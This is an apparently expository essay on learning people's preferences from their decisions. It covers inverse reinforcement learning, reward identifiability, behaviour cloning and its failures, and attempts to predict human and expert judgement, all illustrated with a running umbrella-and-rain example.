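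The Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods give the same answer for a single choice but can differ over a sequence of choices. Suppose a left turn leads to one route, a right turn leads to a fork with two more, and all three routes are equally good. Ramachandran and Amir's rule compares the best route after each turn, so it gives the left turn a probability of 1/2 and each route on the right 1/4. Maximum-entropy IRL gives each of the three routes 1/3.

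### Mistakes or private reasons

Economists reached nearly the same model as maximum-entropy IRL by a different path, which they call dynamic discrete choice. In the version that Rust published in 1987, the reward for an action is r(s, a) + ε(a). Only the person sees ε(a), which stands for her private reasons that day. If the ε's are independent draws from an extreme value distribution with scale 1/β, her choices follow the Boltzmann rule, and her average value in state s, before she learns the ε's, is

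V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

Maximum-entropy IRL uses the same expression when working backwards from the destination. The expression explains why the fork on the right made a right turn more likely, since two routes give her two chances that one will suit her that day.

Someone who makes random mistakes and someone with private reasons can have the same record of decisions, but they need different help. Suppose Ada has w = 10 and β = 1, and the chance of rain is 0.3. Her loss is 1 if she carries the umbrella and averages 3 if she leaves it, and she leaves it about 12% of the time. If those are mistakes, her average loss is 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 3 = 1.24, and an assistant that always packed the umbrella would reduce it to 1. But if she leaves it only when she has a good reason, such as a sore shoulder, her average loss is 0.87 by the formula for V, and the same assistant would raise it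 to 1. Handing over the decision therefore helps someone who makes mistakes, but someone with private reasons should keep the final say, or at least be asked.

Rawat and Rust cite a third reading from Matejka and McKay (2015), who derived the same kind of formula for people who find it hard to gather information about their options. The best help for them might be to read out the forecast.

The assistant can rarely tell from the choices alone which reading is right. In a single environment, a flexible enough reward function will fit any pattern of choices under either of the first two readings. The assistant could look for other evidence, such as whether Ada turns back at the corner to fetch the umbrella. Runs of the same choice are another clue, because a cause such as a sore shoulder can affect her choices all week. Economists usually exclude this kind of persistence by assuming that the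 ε's are independent from one day to the next, which makes the computation manageable.

### What unlimited data leave open

Even with a correct model of the human and an unlimited record of their decisions, the assistant may not be able to determine the reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly, for several kinds of data, which changes to the reward function would leave the data the same. They also examined whether those changes would affect what someone does with the inferred reward function.

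One such change is to the scale of the costs. If carrying the umbrella costs c, Ada takes it with probability σ(β(pw − c)). With c = 1, w = 10 and β = 1, this is σ(10p − 1). With c = 0.5, w = 5 and β = 2, it is σ(2(5p − 0.5)), which is the same probability for every forecast. Unless β is known, the record can't show whether Ada cares a lot and chooses carelessly or cares half as much and chooses more carefully. An assistant packing her bag can ignore the difference, but it matters when the assistant weighs her losses against something on a fixed scale. In the earlier example, asking Ada about w was worthwhile if the interruption cost her less than 0.25. Halving all her costs halves that threshold to 0.125. If the designers have set the cost of an interruption at 0.2, the assistant asks under the original costs but not under the halved ones.

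Adding a constant to every reward also makes no difference to the record. If every outcome were worth 5 more to Ada, she would make the same choices about her umbrella. The constant would matter to an assistant that also decides whether she should go out. Economists deal with this by fixing the value of one action in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people reading serial fiction, which sets the reward for quitting the series at zero and measures all other rewards relative to that. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit the record perfectly and still predict badly when something changes.

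A subtler change is potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the person's reward when she leaves state s and adds γΦ(s′) when she enters the next state s′, where γ is the discount factor. Along any path, these terms cancel except for the Φ of the starting state, which her actions can't change. Every action available in state s therefore loses the same Φ(s) in value, so her choices stay the same.

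For example, Ada grinds coffee beans in the evening, for a reward of −1, and drinks the coffee in the morning, for a reward of 10. With γ at 0.9, the plan is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. If Φ is 5 when there is ground coffee in the kitchen and 0 otherwise, the reward for grinding becomes −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 and the reward for drinking the coffee becomes 10 − 5 = 5. The plan is still worth 3.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 8, so we can't tell from the record whether Ada enjoys grinding or only puts up with it for the sake of the coffee.

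We learn even less about the reward function from people who make no mistakes. If Ada never erred and always took her umbrella at a 0.3 chance of rain, we would learn only that w is more than 3.3. Her occasional mistakes show how much more, provided that they follow the Boltzmann rule with a known β. Skalse and colleagues found that noisy comparisons between two courses of events are likewise more informative than perfect ones, which may reveal only the order of a person's preferences. For example, we could know that Ada prefers a dry walk without the umbrella to carrying it, and carrying it to getting soaked, but not know whether she should take it when the chance of rain is 0.15.

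The extreme case is the zero reward function, which fits anything a perfect decision-maker does because it makes every action optimal. A Boltzmann-rational person with zero reward would choose each option equally often, so any clear pattern in her choices rules out zero reward. Skalse and colleagues rule it out for a perfect decision-maker by assuming that she takes each optimal action at least some of the time, so any action she never takes must be worse.

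All of this assumes that the assistant knows the pattern of a person's errors and what she believed when she chose. Uncertainty about either adds further ambiguity.

### The same person in new surroundings

Most of these ambiguities are harmless if the assistant will act in the same environment where the person made her decisions. Skalse and colleagues proved that a record of decisions by a perfectly rational or Boltzmann-rational person is enough to compute an optimal policy for that environment. They also proved that this guarantee can fail completely when the environment changes.

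Suppose Ada's coffee grinder breaks and no longer produces anything. Running it now lowers her real reward by 1, but an assistant that had learned to value the act of grinding at 3.5 would keep running it.

One remedy is to attach rewards to outcomes as well as actions, so that the 3.5 depends on ground coffee appearing. Potential shaping then does no harm in any environment with the same discount factor, but this introduces another ambiguity. Suppose Ada lives in a town where the chance of rain is 0.3 every day. Her choices show that she loses 3 on average by leaving her umbrella at home, but not which outcome she minds. She might lose 10 when it rains and nothing when it stays dry, or nothing when it rains and 4.3 when it stays dry. The second explanation is implausible, but it fits her choices just as well. If she moves to a town where the chance of rain is 0.9, her average loss without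 the umbrella would be 9 under the first explanation but only 0.43 under the second, so an assistant that had accepted the second would leave the umbrella at home.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the probabilities of an action's possible consequences have changed, then for any value, some reward function fits the old record perfectly and gives the action that average reward in the new environment. Designers can avoid this by requiring rewards to depend only on the state and action, but then potential shaping becomes a problem again.

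A reward function can even be a restatement of the recorded decisions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, under the maximum-entropy model, for any values V(s) assigned to the states, some reward function produces the observed choices. If every V(s) is zero and β is 1, the reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For Ada with w = 10 at a 0.5 chance of rain, that gives −0.02 for taking the umbrella and −4.02 for leaving it. These rewards reproduce her behaviour exactly but contain no information about what she would do under a different forecast.

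Small errors about the environment can also cause serious errors in the inferred reward function. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), none of the three standard human models is robust to even a slight error in the assumed transition probabilities or discount factor. This is a problem in practice because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

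Some methods try to separate the reward from the shaping. Rawat and Rust describe one by Fu and colleagues (2018), which fits a reward and a potential Φ together and keeps only the reward. Fu and colleagues tested it on a simulated four-legged robot by disabling two of its legs. A robot that had learned by imitation failed completely, while one using the separated reward learned a new way to crawl. The proof that the method recovers the true reward, up to a constant, requires that rewards depend only on the state and that the environment has no randomness. An assistant can also work with the ambiguity by checking whether the same action is best under every reward function that fits the record. Economists have shown that some predictions about new policies hold under all such functions.

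### Records from more than one environment

The surest way to learn which outcome Ada minds is to observe her in a place with different weather, such as a drier town where the chance of rain is 0.1. There, she will take the umbrella on half of all mornings if she minds rain, and on about 95% of them if she minds dry days. A couple of weeks of observation would usually be enough to tell which she minds.

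Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that under the maximum-entropy model, observing people with the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments determines that function up to an added constant. The environments can differ in their transition probabilities or in the discount factor. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are not different enough if shaping the reward with one potential in the first and another in the second can produce the same false reward function in both.

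Some environments reveal much more about a person's reward function than others. In the town where the chance of rain is 0.9, an Ada who minds rain would leave her umbrella behind about once in eight years, so measuring that rate would take decades. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the algorithm choose where to watch. The algorithm first observes the expert in each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how much her behaviour in each environment would change if the reward were slightly different, and chooses the environment that would most reduce its remaining uncertainty. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward function that transferred equally well. Their theory assumes that the reward is a weighted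 sum of known features and that β is known. If the assumed β is wrong, the guarantees still hold with an added error.

This suits a driving simulator, where changing the road conditions is easy and a skilled driver's time is expensive. But nobody can choose the environments in a record that already exists, so the assistant has to rely on whatever changes happened in the person's life, such as a house move or a rise in the price of coffee.

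Observing several people in the same environment can also narrow the possible reward functions, even if none of them is very good at the task. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, relax Ng and Russell's linear inequalities. For each person, a number ε limits how far her behaviour falls short of the best possible. The algorithm keeps only the reward functions under which everyone stays within her limit, so adding a person can shrink this set but never enlarge it. The set is certain to shrink if the new person spends enough time on combinations of state and action that nobody had tried before and her ε is small enough. For example, if earlier records cover 20 combinations and she spends a tenth of her time outside them, an ε below 0.005 is enough, on a scale where all the rewards add up to 1.

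The method needs no theory of how people make mistakes, but someone has to supply the ε's, and an ε that is too small can rule out the true reward function. No amount of data can rule out the reward function that values everything equally, because every decision is optimal under it. Kim and colleagues need an extra criterion to avoid choosing it.

### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) shows what IRL can do with a very large record of decisions in a fairly stable environment. It models the world's roads as an MDP with 200 million states and fits the rewards to 110 million trips from a two-week period. Most of the model's 360 million parameters are separate adjustments for individual stretches of road, added to a small neural network that uses features such as travel time, distance and road type.

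The 16% gain in route quality was for driving, and the 24% gain was for mopeds and other two-wheelers. Quality here means accuracy, the share of trips for which the model's best route exactly matched the one the traveller took. For driving worldwide, accuracy was 49.6%, compared with 42.8% for a system that minimised travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns. That is a gain of about 7 percentage points, or 16% of the starting figure. A measure that gives partial credit for overlapping routes rose less, from 0.69 to 0.72. The two-wheeler result comes from only nine metropolitan areas. None of these figures measures whether travellers were happier with their routes.

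The fitted reward function also captures things other than preferences. In Nottingham, the map had marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for passing the gate, which corrected the map's error and improved the model's recommendations. Adjustments like this for individual roads account for about half of the improvement in driving accuracy in the nine test areas. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation mode, who would usually have seen a suggested route, so some of their choices probably reflect Google's earlier suggestions.

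The study is also relevant to how the Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods differ at a fork in the road. Barnes and colleagues built an algorithm that weighs all possible routes for a set number of steps, then assumes the traveller takes the best route from there. Using ten steps gave the most accurate routes, though for driving the gain over the next best IRL method was only about a quarter of a percentage point. With ten steps, the algorithm also trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. The researchers suggest that travellers may do something similar, considering nearby options and only roughly estimating the rest.

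One reason the researchers learned rewards instead of copying drivers' turns directly is that the right turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going. A copied policy therefore needs a separate answer for every destination, while a reward function needs only one number for each turn, whatever the destination. Google can compute these numbers once, store them, and use them in an ordinary route-finding algorithm to plan each trip.

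## Copying a person's judgement

An assistant that imitates someone predicts what she would decide and does that, without working out why. Two other proposals are easy to confuse with imitation because they also rely on predictions about the person. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent predicts how highly a person would rate each action if she thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Owain Evans and colleagues (2018) tried to predict what people would conclude after long reflection. Each slow judgement can take hours to collect, so they proposed training a model on many quick judgements and a few slow ones. They tried this on estimation problems and political claims, but concluded that their data had serious limitations.

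Suppose Ada loses 10 from a soaking and the chance of rain is 0.5.

| Design | What the assistant estimates | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Her loss from a soaking | Packs the umbrella, because 0.5 × 10 is more than 1 |
| Imitation | The probability that she would take it, 0.98 | Packs it on 98 such mornings in 100 |
| Approval-directed action | Her rating of each choice | Packs it if she would rate packing higher |
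| Predicted reflection | Her decision after long thought | Packs it if she would then decide to |

The approval-directed assistant avoids Ada's random slips, since she would approve of packing the umbrella even on a morning when she would forget it. It can also do things she would never have thought of, provided she would recognise them as good. But a mistaken belief that affects her choices will probably affect her ratings too. Predicting what she would decide after reflection could correct a belief she would drop after reading up on the subject. This is difficult to learn from a record, which contains the decisions she made and hardly ever the ones she would have made after a month's thought.

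### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to imitate someone is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict her action from the situation. Training raises the probability the model gives to what she did. If Ada took her umbrella on 49 of the 50 mornings when the chance of rain was 0.5, her clone will take it with a probability of about 0.98 on such mornings. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an early success from 1988, a vehicle called ALVINN that learned to steer from camera images. The vehicle drove across North America using a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units.

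ALVINN's developers also noticed that human drivers rarely stray far from their lane, so a record of their driving contains almost no examples of how to get back. When the clone makes a small mistake, it enters a situation that its training data covers less well, so it is more likely to make another.

Suppose a clone makes a mistake on 1% of steps in familiar situations, and after its first mistake gets every later step wrong. The probability that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Summing this over all steps gives an average of 0.53 wrong steps in a 10-step task and 37 in a 100-step task. If the clone recovered immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 1. A clone that copies Ada's umbrella decisions doesn't have this problem, because forgetting the umbrella today doesn't change tomorrow's forecast.

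The usual remedy is to ask the expert for corrections. In DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Stéphane Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, the clone acts and the expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached. The algorithm adds her answers to the training data, retrains the clone and repeats. The clone learns to recover from its own mistakes. However, this takes a lot of the expert's time, and a record of her past decisions doesn't show what she would have done in situations she never met.

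### A forecast the clone cannot see

Cloning can go wrong even in a one-step decision if the person knew something the clone doesn't. Let Ada's w be 10, and let the forecast chance of rain be 0.1 on half of all days and 0.5 on the other half. On the drier days, both choices have an average cost of 1, so she takes the umbrella half the time. On the wetter days, she takes it 98% of the time and her average cost is 1.07. Overall, she takes it on 74% of days.

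| Who decides | Average cost per day |
|---|---|
| Ada | 1.04 |
| A clone that sees the forecast | 1.04 |
| A clone that doesn't, and packs the umbrella on 74% of days | 1.52 |
| An assistant that infers w = 10 and always packs it | 1.00 |

The clone without the forecast leaves the umbrella at home as often as Ada does, but it can't choose the days when rain is less likely. The chance of rain on those days therefore averages 0.3, which gives an average loss of 3. On the other 74% of days it packs the umbrella, with a loss of 1, so its overall average loss is 0.74 × 1 + 0.26 × 3 = 1.52. Comparing only how often the clone and Ada pack the umbrella would not reveal that they choose different days.

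The assistant in the last row can't see the forecast either. It needs the right human model and must know how often each forecast occurs. Given both, only w = 10 produces a rate of 74% (w = 2 would produce 40%), and the assistant can work out what is best for someone without a forecast. Leaving the umbrella behind would result in an average loss of 3, so the assistant always packs it.

A clone that always made Ada's most common choice would also pack the umbrella every day, for an average loss of 1.00. But this fix doesn't work in general. Suppose four days in five have no chance of rain and the fifth has a 0.9 chance. Ada then takes the umbrella on about 42% of days, so a clone that made her most common choice would never pack it, and its average loss would be 1.80. Ada's choices suit someone who has read the forecast, and copying them doesn't make them good choices for someone who hasn't.

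Sometimes other clues can stand in for the missing information. A clone of Ada that could see the clouds might do fairly well without the forecast. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of learning to drive from silent video of a driver who heard car horns. The paper's algorithm uses a diagram of what causes what to determine whether proper imitation is possible.

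If the hidden fact stays the same for a while, the clone can in principle also learn about it from experience. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies why clones often fail to do so. Suppose Ada has five tins of tea and wants only one of them on any day. When she makes her own tea, she picks the right tin 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. Her expression after a cup correctly shows whether it was the right tea 80% of the time.

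Now a clone takes over. It doesn't know which tea Ada wants today, so it picks green at random, and she frowns. A frown is four times as likely if green is wrong as if it is right, so the odds on green against any other tea should fall by a factor of 4. But in the record, a choice of green was 36 times as likely when she wanted green as when she wanted any other particular tea. The clone treats its own random choice as if Ada had made it, so it multiplies the odds by 36/4 = 9 and becomes more confident in green after every frown.

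This is called latching. In an experiment with the same structure and five options, Swamy and colleagues found that clones that latched still chose correctly only one time in five after 2,000 attempts. A small change in the reliability of the expert or the feedback could determine whether a clone succeeded or failed. A less reliable expert made latching less likely, because her choices were weaker evidence of the right answer. Algorithms that learned while acting, with an expert or a simulator to correct them, matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information at all. They kept track of which actions were their own and didn't count them as evidence.

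### More information, worse copies

Giving the clone more information can make it worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car that has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can predict braking very accurately from the light, without learning to look for pedestrians. When it drives by itself, nobody has braked, so the light never comes on. A clone that sees only the road has to learn the real reasons for braking.

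They also report results from another team, which trained two clones to drive in a realistic video game. One saw the car's recent movements as well as the present scene. It predicted held-out human driving better than the other clone, but it drove about half as far (145 against 269 on the team's distance measure) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Predictive models are normally tested on held-out data from the same source, and here the worse driver scored better on that test. A human is still driving in that data, so misleading clues still help to predict what the driver does.

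To find out which clues matter, de Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any subset of them, then test the subsets. With ten possible clues there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, each giving a different policy. They ask the expert what to do in the situations where these policies disagree most, and this took far fewer questions than DAgger. If no expert is available, they can run the policies and see which earn the most reward, but then someone has to supply a reward.

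Other researchers have looked for remedies that use only the record. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses clones that learn to repeat the expert's previous action, and trains them without further access to the environment. Swamy and colleagues prove that interaction is necessary to prevent errors from compounding, and argue that such methods therefore can't come with strong guarantees. *GABRIL* (2025) adds the human's gaze to the record and uses it to guide what the clone attends to. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), the problem is still open. For example, recent robot policies tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore their instructions. Nobody has shown that a fix for one kind of confusion works for another.

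Inferring a reward function has the same problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments that trained reward functions for three robot tasks on people's comparisons. Even with many comparisons, the learned rewards depended on the wrong features.

### Arguments for and against copying

Copying is attractive mainly because it needs no theory of how people make mistakes. A reward function inferred using a wrong theory can be much worse than a copy. The assistant that considered only 2 and 3 as values of w left the umbrella behind when the chance of rain was 0.3, at an average cost of 3. The average cost for a clone that saw the same forecast would have been 1.24. Copying also keeps an assistant close to what people actually do. A robot that copied a human cleaner would be unlikely to dump its dirt out and clean it up again, because human cleaners don't do that.

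This protection is weaker once compounding errors have led the clone into unfamiliar situations. The clone can also do worse than the person even when it predicts her perfectly. If Ada leaves her umbrella at home on 12% of such mornings for private reasons, such as her sore shoulder, her average cost is 0.87, as before. The clone leaves it just as often, but not specifically on the mornings when her shoulder hurts, so its average cost is still 1.24. The clone can match her behaviour without a theory of her errors, but whether it should depends on why she behaved that way.

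If she makes mistakes, the clone repeats them. Following her most common choice or acting on her predicted approval removes occasional slips, but not consistent mistakes. If Ada relies on a weather app that always reports half the true chance of rain, a clone trained on her choices will leave the umbrella at home on too many wet days. A clone of someone who is still learning what she likes will also repeat her early guesses.

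A perfect copy of Ada can't make better decisions than Ada, though it may make them faster and at any hour. The copy could still be a starting point. AlphaGo, the program that beat a human master at Go, began with a policy learned from human games, as Osa and colleagues mention. It then improved by playing for wins, which the rules of Go define. To improve on a copy of Ada in the same way, the assistant would need a measure of how well her life is going, which brings back the problem of inferring a reward function.

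Another objection is that helping someone often means doing something different from what she would do. When Ada starts collecting ingredients to bake, a clone of her would also collect ingredients, while a useful assistant would fetch the mixing bowl. Designers could copy human assistants instead, but they would need records of skilled helpers at work, and the clone would also copy the helpers' guesses about what Ada wants. Clones of people can still be useful as the human model in an assistance game, and researchers have used them this way in Minecraft.

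Copying is also unreliable when there is little record of a person's past decisions, as with the Danish car tax. Large language models may partly make up for this, because they have learned from the writing of many other people. How much they help depends on how well they predict human decisions.

### How well models predict people

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made the broadest attempt so far to copy human judgement in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built Centaur by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. They trained it on 90% of the participants in each experiment, then tested how well it predicted each choice by the other 10%, given everything that participant had done up to that point.

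Centaur gave the actual choice a probability of about 64% on average (a geometric mean), compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for psychologists' models built for the particular experiments. The corresponding average negative log probabilities were 0.44, 0.58 and 0.56, where lower is better. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did better than Llama on logical reasoning problems, a type of experiment left out of Centaur's training.

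Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this comparison put the psychologists' models at a disadvantage. Researchers normally fit such models to one participant's earlier choices and test them on the same participant's later ones, which is closer to what a personal assistant would do.

They also asked whether Centaur could make a whole series of choices without a human's choices to guide it. This is harder than predicting a person's next choice from her earlier ones. For example, if someone picks the left-hand option 50 times, notices that the right-hand one now gives better rewards, and picks that 50 times, the rule "do the same as last time" predicts 98 of her last 99 choices. But if the rule starts with left and has only its own choices to follow, it never switches to the right.

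In a task of this kind, one option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped after 50 rounds. The choices to be predicted came from a simple learning model, not from people. Centaur predicted them better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, in some runs it never switched options. Llama's play was closer to the expected pattern. In another task, which was part of Centaur's training, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Centaur failed to reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had run the same task and found that Centaur's total winnings were close to people's, so a clone can match a person's overall results without making similar decisions along the way.

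*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in participants' earlier choices. Centaur beat the specialised models even without the task description, but did worse on other tasks without the history of choices. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) also argues, from tests with missing or misleading instructions, that Centaur has a fundamental problem understanding instructions. Like the clone that watched the brake light, an assistant copying a person's decisions would look accurate while the person was still making them and get worse once it had to make them on the person's behalf.

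Centaur predicts the behaviour of unfamiliar participants in experiments, but some researchers have built "digital twins" of particular people. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 people and gave each interview to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. *The AI interviewer* reports that the twins reproduced the participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, nearly as reliably as the participants did two weeks later. The participants' own consistency is a sensible baseline because people don't always give the same answer twice. If someone repeats 80% of her answers, we can't expect a twin to match many more.

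Results on new questions have been weaker. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies on a panel of Americans and on a twin of each person, built from her earlier answers to a large set of questions. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and her twin's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's. Detailed personal data helped predict how participants differed from each other, but hardly improved predictions of a particular person's exact answer. Even if a twin predicted a person's answers accurately, the preferences it expresses might not be hers.

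Expert judgement is a harder test, since experts often disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. A language model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

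Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals they preferred 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only for revised judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues therefore built the benchmark from confident, revised judgements in which one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs.

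To estimate how well a human expert would do, they compared these preferences with scores from the two researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. They drew one of those two scores at random for each proposal, and the higher-scoring proposal matched the benchmark's answer 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the worst scored about 41%. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

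Part of the problem was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told them not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. Giving models examples of the researchers' past judgements helped only some of them. The models' explanations suggested that they were picking up crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. This is a small test of what an assistant with a record of someone's decisions would have to do.

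A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussions. Even a model that predicted their answers perfectly might therefore be wrong about what they would think after a week's work on the idea.

Agreement with experts also can't show whether a model's judgement is better than theirs, because a model that disagreed might have noticed something they missed. But a model may also disagree because its judgement is worse. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI models with the papers that human researchers published in the same four fields. The models' choices of what to work on were far from matching the researchers' choices. Experts who did not know which proposals came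 from AI rated the models' proposals below the human papers, especially on their chance of success. They gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared.

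## People who make mistakes or are still learning what they want

An assistant that copies Ada repeats her mistakes. To correct them, an assistant has to know which of her past choices were mistakes, but the record doesn't label them. Mistakes are easier to identify when people are Boltzmann-rational, because their errors are random and they still choose their best option most often. Real people also make errors that are consistently biased in the same direction.

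Suppose Ada takes her umbrella with probability σ(5p − 1), where p is the chance of rain. She takes it on 44% of mornings when p is 0.15 and 82% when p is 0.5. A Boltzmann-rational Ada who loses 5 from a soaking and 1 from carrying the umbrella would behave exactly this way. So would an Ada who loses 10 from a soaking but is short-sighted and gives only half weight to discomfort that is hours away. When the chance of rain is 0.15, only the second Ada would be better off taking the umbrella.

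### Planners and rewards

Choosing between these explanations is hard. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word planner for whatever turns a person's reward function into her behaviour, including all her biases and limitations. The assistant has to infer the reward function, but it sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. Here are four pairs of planner and reward function that produce Ada's choices.

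| Planner | Carrying | Soaking | Best at p = 0.15 | Best at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the better option | −1 | −5 | Leave it | Pack it |
| The same, but gives later discomfort half weight | −1 | −10 | Pack it | Pack it |
| Usually picks the worse option | +1 | +5 | Pack it | Leave it |
| Follows a fixed habit, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Either | Either |

The anti-rational Ada, who enjoys getting soaked but keeps avoiding it, is absurd, but she fits the record because reversing the signs of β, w and c in the formula σ(β(pw − c)) gives the same value. Here c is how much she dislikes carrying the umbrella. The indifferent Ada also fits, because her planner is a list of what she does.

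For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, even if only by ignoring it. The record of a person's behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function on its own. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the assistant already knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, so more data cannot help. The assistant could learn which outcome Ada minded by watching her in a drier town only because it already had the right human model.

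They also cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) on how much the assistant could lose because of this ignorance. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose under any reward function.

Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function, and argue as follows.

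1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can generate the person's policy by running the planner on the reward function, which takes only a little extra code. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The indifferent pair consists of the policy, an instruction to ignore the reward function, and a reward of zero. It is therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. Turning the correct pair into its anti-rational opposite takes two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple.
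4. The correct pair is a good deal more complex than the simplest ones, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

The first three steps are proofs, provided that the programming language can express these small operations briefly. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair is a single character, but only if they already knew the correct pair. Counting the program's running time as well as its length makes no difference.

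The fourth step is a conjecture, and the evidence for it is that human irrationality takes a lot of detail to describe. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of someone's biases would have to state how strongly this affects her, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But even if the conjecture were false, we could not use simplicity to distinguish what Ada wants from its exact opposite.

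### What could settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an assistant can't rely on observation alone and needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake. People must already share some of these, since they often agree that a friend is acting against her own interests. The practical issue is how much an assistant has to assume.

One approach is to study Ada in a task where her reward is known, such as a choice between money now and more money this evening. If she treats 10 euros this evening as worth 5 now, the assistant could apply the same half weight to her umbrella choice and conclude that she loses 10 from a soaking. This assumes that she wanted the money, which seems safe, and that she treats rain as she treats money, which is less safe. Without the second assumption, the assistant can't rule out that she plans sensibly about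 money and perversely about rain.

Another approach is to learn her biases from many tasks whose rewards are all unknown. This helps a lot if the planner is the same throughout, because a single set of biases then has to explain everything she does. However, reversing both the planner and every reward function would fit all the tasks equally well. Knowing that she wants more money in one task would settle the direction for all the others. Alternatively, the assistant can start by assuming that she is roughly rational. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tries to learn the planner from data. In an early version, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, the planner starts out Boltzmann-rational and then adapts to fit someone who makes systematic errors.

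The assistant could also ask Ada. If she comes home soaked and says she should have taken the umbrella, that favours the short-sighted explanation. This inference needs only a weak assumption about her honesty, which is necessary because her answer is itself more behaviour, and an anti-rational person might say the opposite of what she means.

Ada's reports are less useful for finding out how much she minds. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values depend on trivial things, such as the order of the questions. In a study of a well-known puzzle about risky choices, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other one. If Ada says at breakfast that the umbrella isn't worth carrying and in the evening that it was, the assistant still has to decide which statement to believe.

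Finally, an observer could look at how she reaches her decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win his money and think, based on the cards, that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that his hand is better. She makes the same move under exactly opposite reward functions, but her reasoning is different. Reading that reasoning would reveal what she wants, provided that the observer could tell which part of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob.

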